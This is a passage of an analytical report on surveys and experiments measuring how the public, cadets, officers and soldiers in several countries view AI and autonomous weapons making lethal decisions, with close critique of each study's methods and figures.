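In ITIF's poll, 79% of Americans wanted a human to always make the final decision to use lethal force. Experiments suggest that far fewer would still say "always" if the machine endangered fewer civilians.

### Telling firm views from conditional ones

The simplest way to find out whether opposition is principled or conditional is to ask opponents for their reasons, as Ipsos did in its 2020–21 poll. Of those who opposed autonomous weapons, about 66% said that letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line, 53% that the weapons would be unaccountable and 42% that they might malfunction, according to *Algorithmic Aversion?* by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka. Many people evidently gave more than one reason, so the poll cannot show whether someone who mentioned both the moral line and malfunctions would remain opposed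 if engineers fixed the malfunctions.

Pollsters can also ask people whether they agree with a statement that allows no exceptions, such as "machines should never decide to kill." Agreement shows that respondents reject all exceptions only if they mean "never" literally.

A survey experiment tests the view instead of asking people to describe it. Suppose that, in the launcher case, 20% of one random group would let the software decide if told it makes as many mistakes as the crews, and 55% of a second random group would if told it makes half as many. Chance aside, the error rate changes the answers of at least 35 people in every 100. At most, the 45% who still refuse are opposed on principle. Some of them may instead doubt the figures or want a bigger improvement.

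### Six uses of military AI in nine countries

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked about six uses of AI instead of a single weapon. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adult internet users for the study between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with 1,000 in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated each use from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

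Three of the uses involve lethal force and three do not. Within each set, the researchers meant the first use to represent decision support, the second a system with a human in the loop, and the third an autonomous system. The averages below give each country equal weight.

| Use described to respondents | Intended category | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The military uses AI to analyze satellite images and identify enemy supply routes | Non-lethal, decision support | 5.27 | Finland 5.04 | China 5.50 |
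| AI systems analyze current combat information and recommend safe evacuation routes | Non-lethal, human in the loop | 5.15 | Britain 4.94 | China 5.47 |
| An AI system controls drones that specifically disrupt enemy communications | Non-lethal, autonomous | 5.10 | Britain 4.71 | China 5.52 |
| AI is used to identify potential targets for future air strikes | Lethal, decision support | 5.05 | Britain 4.67 | China 5.41 |
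| AI systems make suggestions for attack options based on real-time data during ongoing combat | Lethal, human in the loop | 4.92 | Britain 4.45 | China 5.40 |
| An AI-run defence system automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention | Lethal, autonomous | 4.51 | Britain 3.89 | Taiwan 5.06 |

The first five uses received similar ratings, but the automatic defence system came last in every country. People were comfortable with AI that recommends evacuation routes, although a bad route can kill as many people as a bad strike. They seem to care about whether the AI is meant to kill, not just how many people a mistake could kill.

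The survey cannot show how much people value a human in the loop, because neither use in that category mentions one. The sentence about the suggested attack doesn't say that somebody has to approve it, though a reader may assume so. In the terms of the launcher case, it describes a decision-support system. The drones that disrupt communications could also have an operator. Only the last description states that no human intervenes, which may explain part of its lower rating. None of the six describes a human on the loop.

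Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that the last use is also defensive. An offensive weapon would probably have scored lower, because a system that protects a base sounds more acceptable than a drone circling a district in search of targets. The wording is also ambiguous, since "enemy units" could mean vehicles or soldiers.

Jungherr and colleagues write that average support for every use was above the midpoint in every country, but they give the midpoint as 3.5. The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, and later in the same passage they correctly place Britain's average of 3.89 for the automatic defence system below it. The answers of the 767 British respondents who rated that system varied widely, about as much as if equal numbers had chosen each of the seven points. The margin of error puts Britain's average between roughly 3.75 and 4.03, a range that includes the midpoint, so Britain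 was split and did not clearly lean against the system. Germany's average of 4.15 was only just above the midpoint.

The share of people who answered "cannot assess" instead of giving a rating ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People with stronger moral objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to leave all six uses unrated, so the averages probably make the public look slightly more accepting than it is.

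The nine-country survey also casts doubt on Public First's finding, from the same weeks, that Germans were unusually willing to accept machine decisions. It included four of the five countries in Public First's poll. Among those four, Germans rated the automatic defence system lower than the French and Americans did, and only the British rated it lower. The two surveys asked different questions, but if Germans really were unusually willing to accept machine decisions, the results of both should have shown it.

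### Who supports military AI

Jungherr and colleagues then averaged each person's six ratings and compared the result with that person's other views. The coefficient, *b*, is the estimated difference in support between two people who are one point apart on one seven-point measure but alike on the others and in age, gender and education. The second column below gives the same estimate for the automatic defence system alone.

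| One point more on this measure | All six uses | Automatic defence system only |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.45 | +0.53 |
| Hawkishness (acceptance of military force) | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| AI is risky for society | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| Confidence in the international order | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Trust in China, Russia and the United States | −0.02 | +0.07 |
| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.01 | −0.13 |

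Belief in AI's benefits was easily the strongest predictor. Someone who scores 6 on it would rate military AI about 1.35 points higher than someone who scores 3. The questions behind that score asked, for example, whether AI would make the economy grow and help governments manage crises, and none of them mentioned war. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that people largely judge military AI as they judge AI in general. But Ipsos questioned each person only once, so the survey cannot show that good experiences with a chatbot *make* anyone more willing to accept AI in targeting.

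Nationality mattered much less than individual views. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive.

To measure principled opposition, the researchers asked how far people agreed with three statements: that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. Agreement was high, with national averages from 5.1 in China to 5.8 in Italy, but it did not predict support across the six uses (*b* = −0.01). Five of the six uses do not clearly let a machine decide to kill, which makes this result less surprising.

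For the automatic defence system, opposition did lower support. Jungherr and colleagues report a standardised coefficient of −0.17. They seem to have standardised only the predictors, so support falls by about a sixth of a point on the seven-point scale when opposition rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary (here about 1.3 points). Moving from neutral (4) to complete agreement (7) with the moral objections lowers the predicted rating by 0.4 points, while the same move on AI's benefits raises it by 1.6.

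### Why moral objections predict so little

A coefficient can only account for differences between people. If nearly everyone dislikes the idea of machines deciding to kill, that dislike could explain why the automatic system came last in all nine countries without explaining why one person rated it lower than another. A small coefficient is therefore weak evidence that the objection is unimportant.

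The answers also suggest that people use "never" loosely. Spaniards on average rated their agreement that machines should never decide over life and death without human control at 6.1 out of 7, but they gave the automatic defence system 4.9. Some may have counted switching the system on as human control, and others may have imagined it destroying empty vehicles. But on questions unrelated to AI, respondents in Germany, Italy, Spain and Taiwan on average agreed both that military force is never justified and that their country should do everything it can, including using military force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states.

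Some respondents may tend to agree with whatever they read. That would help explain the survey's oddest result, that people who saw *more* risk in AI were more supportive of military AI, even of the automatic system. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people who think AI is dangerous may want their own side to have it, or that a high risk score may just mean that someone considers AI important. A habit of choosing high numbers would produce the same pattern, because it raises a person's scores for benefits, risks and support together. It would also raise scores for principled opposition, which would hide some of the effect of moral objections on support. Ipsos removed people who gave the same answer all the way down a grid under suspicious conditions, but that catches only extreme cases.

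### The first experiments

Michael Horowitz, later a Pentagon official, published an early survey experiment on autonomous weapons in 2016. Americans became more supportive when they read that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives or would protect US troops. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, whose own survey had found about 55% of Americans opposed, thought the test was unfair. She argued in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, that Horowitz had told people about the weapons' usefulness but not about side effects or moral concerns. She thought he had therefore measured when people will set their morals aside rather than what their morals are.

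Horowitz replied on the same blog (Duck of Minerva, *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, 2016) that if even those arguments had failed to raise support, that would have been especially strong evidence of public opposition. He also suggested testing moral and humanitarian arguments on both sides. He and Carpenter were partly addressing different questions. A one-sided argument is a good way to test whether opposition can weaken, but a poor way to estimate how many people would oppose the weapons after hearing both sides in a public debate.

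According to Jungherr and colleagues, Horowitz's later work with Sarah Maxey, *Morally Opposed?* (2026), supports the division between principled and conditional opposition. But an experiment with error rates shows that not every opponent fits neatly into one group.

### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

In June 2022 Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka recruited 999 American adults through the online platform Prolific. They read about a UN-backed force fighting the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force's commander has heard of a suspected training camp in a village and must choose between two drones. A human pilot controls one remotely and decides what to hit, while a computer program controls the other and chooses the target itself once somebody activates it. Both drones would keep the force's own troops out of danger, so protecting soldiers was not a reason to prefer the autonomous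 one.

The researchers randomly varied what participants read about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

| What participants read about the risk | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| No comparison of the two drones | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher with the human pilot | about 61% |
| Much higher with the human pilot | about 66% |

The researchers give the first figure in their text, and the others follow from their odds ratios. Odds are the number of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who did not, so 7% means odds of 7 to 93. The odds doubled from the first group to the second (odds ratio 2.0), rose tenfold from the second to the third (10.2) and barely changed after that (1.2). Chance could explain the last increase. The first increase is also uncertain because it lost statistical significance when the researchers excluded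 participants who had misremembered the risk figures.

When the risks were equal, about 87% still preferred the human pilot. Most participants therefore valued a human decision for some reason other than accuracy, but a modest reduction in the risk to civilians outweighed that preference for about half of the sample.

About a third still chose the human pilot even when this was much more dangerous for civilians. That is probably the best available estimate of how many Americans oppose machine decisions on principle, however well the machine performs. It is more likely to be too high than too low, since it includes anyone who disbelieved the figures or read carelessly. The group had only about 200 people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 27% to 41%. The participants were also better educated than the average American.

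The other two thirds did not necessarily approve of the strike, because anyone who first answered "neither" then had to pick a drone. Respondents also could not choose software that proposes a target for an officer to approve. Many might have preferred that option, just as most of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted both a human and an AI to read medical scans.

A separate survey of 300 Americans helps to explain why only 7% chose the autonomous drone when they read nothing about relative risk. Respondents guessed that the risk of hitting the wrong target was around 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Most people in the main experiment who saw no risk figures and preferred the pilot gave similar reasons, such as a human's better chance of recognising innocent civilians. When a poll doesn't mention accuracy, most people therefore assume that the autonomous machine is less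 accurate.

But participants had to take the researchers' figures as given. In a real debate, an army would announce its own error rates, critics would dispute them, and few voters could check them. The experiment shows how people would choose if they believed the machine was safer, but persuading them of that may be much harder.

Most earlier experiments surveyed only Americans and often used terrorist targets, which might have made respondents more willing to accept any weapon. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, reported in *Mind over Metal*. Information about targeting risks had similar effects in all four countries, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.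 Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall, which is consistent with the high Chinese ratings in the nine-country survey.

### Responsibility and dignity

British focus groups repeatedly asked who would answer for a mistake. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested whether telling people who would be held accountable reassured them. One group in their experiment read that the risks were equal and that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful killings of civilians. This group was not significantly more likely to choose the autonomous drone than people who read only that the risks were equal. With about 200 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed an effect smaller than ten percentage points, but they repeated the test in a survey of 1,037 people and again found no significant difference.

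Only eight of the 216 participants who had read no risk comparison mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice. When asked directly in the larger survey, 57% said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than others to choose that drone. Focus group participants have an hour to reach the subject, while people typing a sentence into a survey usually stop at their first reason. The focus groups may therefore show that people care about responsibility once they think about it, but not that it determines which weapon they would accept.

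In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments with a representative sample of Americans, varying how much a drone did by itself. The more autonomous the drone was, the less people blamed its operator for civilian deaths. This is the beginning of a responsibility gap as the public perceives it, although people who excuse the operator may still blame the commander, as the Estonian groups did.

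The same experiments found that autonomy had little effect on trust in the drone's reliability, which seems to conflict with the guesses of 55% and 37%. A difference in method may explain this. The 300 Americans who guessed the risks judged both drones side by side, which invites comparison. If Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer's respondents each read about only one degree of autonomy, they had nothing to compare it with.

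The results give only limited support to campaigners' arguments about dignity. A month after the main experiment, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka questioned 836 of the participants again. They asked whether even terrorists deserve to be treated with dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automatic execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously than existing methods. People who scored higher on these questions were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But the link was not statistically significant among those who had read that the human pilot posed a greater risk to civilians.

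In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a piloted drone and by an autonomous one, yet 41% thought being killed by the computer program was less ethical. Some participants in the main experiment also gave reasons of principle, such as that killing "needs to be done by human hands", but none used the word "dignity". Campaigners who follow Rosert and Sauer's advice to put dignity first may therefore be describing a common objection with a word that few people connect to it.

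Heyns compared machine killing to a computer passing sentence in court. A registered experiment, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, would test whether people see the two as similar. The plan was to ask roughly 1,500 American adults in May 2026 about either autonomous weapons or AI judges, under different forms of governance. If people object equally to both, they probably object to machines making grave decisions about people, not specifically to machines killing them.

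### When rivals build the weapons first

Opposition can also depend on what other countries do. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025, support for developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons rose from 39% to 53% when people supposed that other countries had developed them first. Opposition fell from 48% to 32%, according to Vigers and Lall in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. Strong support rose from 12% to 25%, according to Axios.

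Opposition fell by 16 points from 48%, so at least a third of the original opponents must have dropped their opposition. The true share could be higher, because anyone who became opposed would have offset someone who stopped being opposed. Gallup seems to have asked the same people both questions. Respondents who notice that a pollster has added a fact may feel they are supposed to react to it, so a cleaner test would give each version to a random half.

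Support for AI in warfare also rose in a Brookings poll when respondents considered adversaries who were developing it. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel's *AI on the Battlefield?* (2025) examined the same question with 2,500 Americans, and Jungherr and colleagues cite it as evidence that perceived competition is associated with greater support.

The 32% who remained opposed in Gallup's poll are close to the third who kept the human pilot in the drone experiment, but the two groups may have different reasons. Some of Gallup's remaining opponents may dislike arms races but have no objection to a machine that makes fewer mistakes. Gallup also asked about developing the weapons, not using them, so someone could want the country to have them because a rival does and still want an officer to approve every strike.

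## Asking officers, cadets and soldiers

Most people polled about autonomous weapons will never have to use one, and researchers have put related questions to far fewer people who might. The groups range from ten soldiers to about 800 cadets, and the questions differ too much for the answers to be combined. Most of these practitioners want people to keep control of lethal force, but how firmly they insist on it depends on what the system does, how accurate it is and how many civilians it kills.

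### Nine descriptions for each officer

Paul Lushenko, a lieutenant colonel who teaches at the US Army War College, ran two experiments in October 2023 with officers studying there and at the Naval War College. Most were aged 36 to 55, and the armed forces will choose future generals and admirals from officers like them.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports the first experiment. Officers imagined a large war in which US Army forces use a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. A program randomly set nine features of the technology: where it operated, its purpose, its precision, how much it did without a human, how many civilians it killed, how many US soldiers it saved, how much it helped the mission, who regulated it and which other country had it. Each officer rated nine such descriptions from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Nearly 100 officers gave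 usable answers, for a total of over 800 ratings, according to Lushenko's earlier article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point.

This design, called a conjoint experiment, separates the effects of features that people tend to associate with each other. People tend to assume that an autonomous weapon is inaccurate, like the Americans who guessed that an autonomous drone had a 55% risk of hitting the wrong target. Lushenko's program drew each feature separately, so the fully autonomous systems had about the same mix of precision and civilian deaths as the systems under human control. If officers trusted the autonomous systems less, the reason was either autonomy itself or chance. The same 800 ratings allow this comparison for every other feature.

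Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.1 is worth 0.4 points of the original scale.

| Change in the description | Change in average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of partial human control | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
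| Gathering intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

Full autonomy lowered officers' trust slightly less than maximum precision raised it. If the effects add up, officers would trust a fully autonomous system of the highest precision about as much as a moderately precise one that left people some control. The highest civilian death toll lowered trust more than three times as much as full autonomy did. The officers therefore valued human control for some reason besides accuracy but gave more weight to civilian lives, as did the members of the public who chose between two drones over a Nigerian village.

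Officers' trust in fully autonomous systems still averaged 0.59, above the neutral point of 0.5, compared with 0.68 for systems with partial human control. They also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so they wanted both the machine's help and human control. They were warier of machines that kill, and trust fell by 0.12 when Lushenko looked at full autonomy and strikes together.

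Some officers' written comments were firmer than these averages. One wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision", and another said they would never fully trust AI, however good it became. A third did not rule out strike systems "without a human to hold accountable" but wanted their precision to be above 95%.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about who should make the final decision. The 800 ratings came from fewer than 100 people, so they are much weaker evidence about officers in general than ratings from 800 officers would be. Lushenko asked about trust, which he defines as the expectation that a technology will perform reliably. An officer can expect a weapon to work exactly as designed and still think that it should not decide whom to kill.

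### Tactical and strategic decisions

The nine features did not include whether the decision was strategic or made on the battlefield. *AI, trust, and the war room* presents the answers as evidence about strategic decisions, such as those leaders make when they debate using force abroad, while the Modern War Institute article, published two years earlier, presents the same answers as evidence about the battlefield. The scenario mentioned only army forces using a new technology in a large war. Lushenko argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level, but this experiment did not test that.

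His second experiment, reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023), did vary the level of decision. It divided officers into five groups. Two groups read about AI used for tactical decisions on the battlefield, and two read about AI used for strategic decisions. In each pair, one group read that humans oversaw the AI and the other that a machine did. The fifth group, the baseline, read about an AI technology with no mention of decision level or oversight.

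In the launcher case, human oversight of a tactical decision would mean that software proposes the strike and an officer approves it. With machine oversight, the software would give orders to the crew. Lushenko calls this minotaur warfare, after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body, because the machine makes the decisions and the soldiers carry them out.

Trust was 18.8% below the baseline when a machine oversaw strategic decisions and 10.5% below it when humans did, so human oversight removed nearly half of the loss. Lushenko singles out two differences as significant, and both concern strategy. Support for adopting the technology also fell by 18.3% when a machine oversaw strategic decisions. When a machine oversaw tactical decisions, support differed from the baseline by only about 6.5%, and officers supported this use more than the other three.

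These officers were most reluctant to let a machine direct a war and less troubled by one directing a fight. Public polls are almost entirely about targets and strikes, so they provide little evidence of what the public thinks about the decisions that worried the officers most.

The officers also supported machine-run tactics more than they trusted them. Lushenko thinks they expected such systems to find and hit targets faster than an enemy could. In a podcast from the US Army War College (Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*), he added that senior officers had been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust", because their leaders kept calling the technology game-changing. That may be right, but an officer who doubts a new weapon may also have a sensible reason to support it, such as wanting the army to buy a few and test them.

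### Cadets in Australia and the United States

*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) reports the largest and oldest of these surveys. In early 2019, Galliott and Wyatt asked more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24, how willing they would be to deploy on a combat mission in a team with potentially lethal robots. The survey described four kinds of robot.

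The first robot needed an operator for every function, and only 3.3% of cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with it. The second could perform some preprogrammed functions by itself under human control, and 6% were reluctant. The third could decide how to use force within predefined areas without needing direct human oversight, which makes it an autonomous weapon. Even so, 51.7% were at least somewhat willing to serve beside it, about 32% were reluctant and the rest were unsure. The fourth needed no human input, set its own tasks in any environment and learned from its mistakes.

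About 47% of the cadets were reluctant to deploy with the fourth robot, although Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a significant majority would be unwilling. The share was 41.9% among navy cadets, 48.2% among army cadets and 50% among air force cadets, and the overall figure weights these by the size of each service. Galliott and Wyatt may have counted unsure cadets as well. They did so in a note on army cadets and the third robot, where they added the 16.4% who were unsure to reach "almost 52 percent" expressing discomfort.

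Even a correct figure would not show how many cadets want a human to make the final decision. A cadet could refuse to stand near a robot that might shoot its own side, yet accept its use elsewhere. Another might dislike the robot but deploy because soldiers follow orders. The large drop between the second and third robots shows that many cadets care about who controls the use of force. The drop between the third and fourth is harder to explain because the fourth robot also learned and was not limited to a fixed area.

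The cadets also rated how important various possible risks were. Over 86% rated targeting accuracy as important, 83% safety and 75.5% the loss of human control, but only 59.4% rated accountability as important. Galliott and Wyatt suggest that more cadets feared a robot going rogue than disputes about who was to blame. As future officers, they may also have assumed that they would be held responsible anyway.

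In November 2023 Lushenko gave his nine-feature experiment to nearly 500 American cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students at ordinary universities. They trusted the systems more than the war-college officers did and accepted lower accuracy, particularly when a system contributed most to the mission. In Quinnipiac's poll, the cadets' generation was the most opposed to letting AI select targets. The two surveys asked different things, but the contrast is a reason not to explain the cadets' answers by their age, since people who sign up for officer training are not typical 20-year-olds.

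Sparrow, Lushenko's fellow guest on the podcast, doubted that growing up with computers is a good reason for armies to defer to young people. Long familiarity with a technology can teach people how it works, but it can also make them stop noticing its flaws.

### Finnish staff officers

Turunen and Keinonen, in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed students on Finland's general staff officer course between 2023 and 2025. The students were officers with ten to fifteen years of service, from every branch and the Border Guard. Of those invited, 69% took part, giving 134 responses. Because of this high response rate, the sample represents its group better than the other practitioner samples do.

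One statement, which came close to the question of the final decision, was that advanced AI "could independently manage" precisely defined and limited military operations, including giving orders to soldiers. An officer who opposes this might still agree with the statement, because "could" may refer only to what software will be capable of. Officers were also told to assume that the law allowed such uses, which set legal objections aside, but they were told to assume as well that other NATO members had approved similar ones.

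Many wrote in their comments that AI must not make decisions about human lives or lethal force and that a human should always have the last word. Others made an exception when there was practically no alternative to the action, and thought that AI could then issue the order as well as a person. One officer suggested that AI might command autonomous systems but not people, which is nearly the opposite of the usual public worry about machines directing weapons.

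Turunen and Keinonen summarise the officers' condition as "Human-on-the-Loop", but officers who wanted the last word were asking for a human *in* the loop. Someone quoting only the summary could report that Finnish officers accept machines firing unless someone intervenes, but the officers' comments do not support that.

Opinion seems to have shifted during the study. The survey also asked whether armed forces should limit AI to routine data collection and monitoring. By autumn 2025 most respondents wanted to use AI as widely as possible, because they thought limits would give an adversary the advantage. Different students took the course each year, so individual officers did not necessarily change their minds. Turunen and Keinonen conclude that a small nation "cannot afford moral superiority". The survey does not support a claim that strong, because an officer can oppose limiting AI to routine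 tasks and still want a human to approve every strike.

### Soldiers at American exercises

Soldiers, unlike the officers who decide on strikes, have to stand next to the weapons. In *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gathered the views of more than 130 soldiers, mostly American, between December 2023 and September 2024. The researchers, who work for the US Army centre that develops armaments, handed out questionnaires after live-fire and mock-combat exercises and also posted them online.

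In the questionnaire on lethal autonomous weapons, 88 respondents answered 15 questions in their own words. Some would never use such a weapon. Some would accept one if a human supervised it, gave permission or pulled the trigger, and others fully accepted AI decisions from identification to attack. Mezzacappa and colleagues do not say how many took each position. They report that respondents were more comfortable with AI that detects and identifies targets than with AI that attacks them, and that respondents wanted an emergency stop.

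In their own words, the soldiers asked for at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100% for friendly forces and civilians. But when a separate questionnaire asked 22 soldiers how confident the AI would have to be before they acted, their average answer was between 70% and 80%. If the AI's stated confidence is correct, one in four of the targets it reports at 75% is something else. The two answers may be compatible, because the questionnaire covered every stage from detection to attack. A soldier might point a camera at a shape that has a 70% chance of being a tank without being ready to fire at it.

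Mezzacappa and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their survey and write that future surveys should distinguish better between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous systems and use simpler questions. They also asked soldiers for advice to engineers developing fully autonomous weapons. That request presupposes that the weapons will arrive, so a soldier who opposed them altogether had to reject the questionnaire's premise.

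### Interviews with experts

Few researchers have talked to practitioners at length. Pekarev, whose Estonian focus groups discussed the armed robot in the forest, also held in-depth interviews with military experts in 2021. Pekarev's thesis applies the same research questions to both groups, including how human and machine decisions about life and death differ and who would be responsible for a war crime. This allows a rare comparison of citizens and practitioners in one country at one time. However, Pekarev then asks about the two groups' "converging opinions", with no matching question about where they diverge. Pekarev gathered the data with a research group from the Estonian Military Academy, which may have made the experts more open about technical matters but more careful about criticising the army.

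In Britain, the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) covers battlefield command as a whole and draws on interviews with defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading the adoption of AI. It identifies legal accountability, the limits of the technology and the role of private companies as difficulties, and predicts that AI will change how command posts work without replacing commanders.

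No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked targeting staff, drone operators or military lawyers, as distinct groups, who should make the final decision. Their answers would be especially useful because a lawyer who has advised on many strikes knows which facts usually turn up late, and a drone operator knows how long it takes to notice a child in the video.

### Supporting the strike or controlling it

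Since the Iran war, practitioners have argued about the question in public. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, retired Air Force general David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished AI "supporting the kill chain" from AI "controlling" it. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Joseph Votel, who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, favoured using AI in choosing targets because his command had collected far more information than its analysts could process.

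Deptula's test is whether commanders and operators keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force", which is almost the wording of the Pentagon's directive. The test is less strict than it sounds, because a commander who thinks carefully before sending an armed drone to circle over a district might meet it, even though the drone then chooses its own target.

Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel who had pressed his superiors to investigate a deadly American airstrike in Syria, used land mines to show the danger. A mine cannot tell friend from foe and is hard to recall once laid. Ross Coffman, a retired general, said that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were aiming to replace humans, and gave the example of a weapon that fires when its sensor detects movement. That weapon follows the same logic as a mine, but with a better sensor.

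*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues for human judgement from the experience of a Ranger platoon in a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. An advocate of autonomous weapons could cite the same firefight as proof that humans identify people badly under pressure. Deciding between the two readings would require knowing whether software would have had the information that the soldiers lacked.

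Others think that requiring human approval will lead to lost lives or battles. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to get drone operators off the battlefield and ultimately make drones fully autonomous. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. But Fedorov's first step is to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country, which doesn't require a machine to make the final decision. Neither did the use of armed ground robots that held Ukrainian positions for 45 days in late 2025, because they were under remote control.

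*The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, makes a different argument, based on speed. It argues that software can shorten observation and analysis almost to nothing, but the whole cycle still runs at a human pace as long as a person decides. An enemy without that step would be faster by orders of magnitude. The article's evidence comes from computer security, where the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed use in an attack fell from a year in about 2021 to under a day in 2026. The article limits its argument to particular kinds of decision and calls lethal force the hardest of them.

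Hill and Gerras (2024) go further in *Beyond Belief*, written for the US Army War College, where half of Lushenko's experiment took place. They argue that moral concerns should not limit the development of military AI that makes lethal decisions independently. They observe that "we should not do it" is no evidence for "we cannot do it", and that moral objections have rarely stopped anyone from inventing a weapon. Both points are fair, but neither shows that an army should *use* such a system. Hill and Gerras themselves think that governments regulate weapons better after they have spread.

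Both camps can cite American operations in Iran as evidence. The Pentagon's AI chief reported 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. If a human really approved each strike, as officials say, approval did not prevent a very fast campaign, and the argument from speed is much weaker outside missile defence and similar emergencies. If the approvals were hurried, the campaign shows that "supporting" may differ little from "controlling". Critics raised that possibility at a Washington hearing in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

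### Practitioners' reasons and the public's

Practitioners and the public give many of the same reasons for their views, but researchers have rarely asked both groups the same question. The table shows the most comparable results side by side.

| Reason | Public | Practitioners | How well the questions match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A somewhat lower risk to civilians raised the choice of an autonomous drone from about 13% to 61% | Maximum precision raised officers' trust by 0.11 | Fairly well: both are experiments, but one measured a choice and the other trust |
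| Accountability | Naming officers who would answer for deaths had no significant effect | 59.4% of Australian cadets called accountability an important risk | Badly: an experiment and a rating |
| Own soldiers' lives | Estonians who chose machines to defend them usually wanted to spare fellow citizens | Over 80% of Australian cadets called reducing harm to their own forces important | Partly: both concern protection, but the cadets were rating their own safety |
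| Rivals | Support for developing autonomous weapons rose from 39% to 53% if others had them first | Which other country had the technology did not affect officers' trust | Badly: development and trust |
| The enemy | 71% of Americans saw no difference in dignity between deaths from piloted and autonomous drones | Fewer than 12% of Australian cadets called reducing harm to enemy fighters important | Badly: dignity and physical harm |

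The two results on rivals are probably compatible. If China builds an autonomous weapon, that may be a reason for the United States to build one too, but it does not make the American weapon any more reliable. An officer asked about trust should therefore give the same answer whether or not China has one. In Lushenko's other experiment, however, officers who thought foreign adoption compelled the United States to follow reported more trust. Finnish officers also cited Russia when they justified using AI. If Gallup asked officers its question, their answers might well change as the public's did.

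Officers and the public may differ in how they respond to regulation. Lushenko cites earlier research in which changes in regulation did not affect public support for AI. Among officers, international regulation raised trust by about as much as full autonomy lowered it. Officers have a personal interest in clear rules because they could face an inquiry or a trial after a bad strike. Approval by Congress also seemed to go with higher trust, although that result was statistically weak. Lushenko suggests such approval may help shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong.

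That gives "accountability" two meanings. The British participants in the focus groups held by Hadlington and colleagues wanted to know who would answer to the victims, while an officer may want to know whether he or she will be blamed for a machine's error. Both would tick the same box in a survey, but a promise to hold commanders responsible for whatever the software does would reassure the participants and alarm the officer.

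Practitioners also worry about things few civilians would think of. The American soldiers asked about batteries, weather, weight and network connections. They judged the whole weapon, not just its software. Some doubted that it would work in mud before even considering whether it should make any decisions.

### How samples, rank and policy affect the answers

Participation in these studies was mostly voluntary, and people with strong feelings about AI are probably more likely to volunteer. The Finnish survey has the lowest risk of this bias because over two thirds of those invited answered. Lushenko calls his officers a convenience sample, meaning people he could reach, and says they do not represent the US forces. The soldiers who met the Army's researchers at exercises had often just spent days trying out new equipment, which could have left them impressed or annoyed.

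It would be a mistake to average the answers of officers, cadets and soldiers into one "military view", because the groups differ in what they stand to lose or gain and in their experience. A senior officer who hands a decision to software gives up some authority, while a private has none to give up and may gain a machine that enters a dangerous building first. The cadets had never commanded anyone in combat when they answered.

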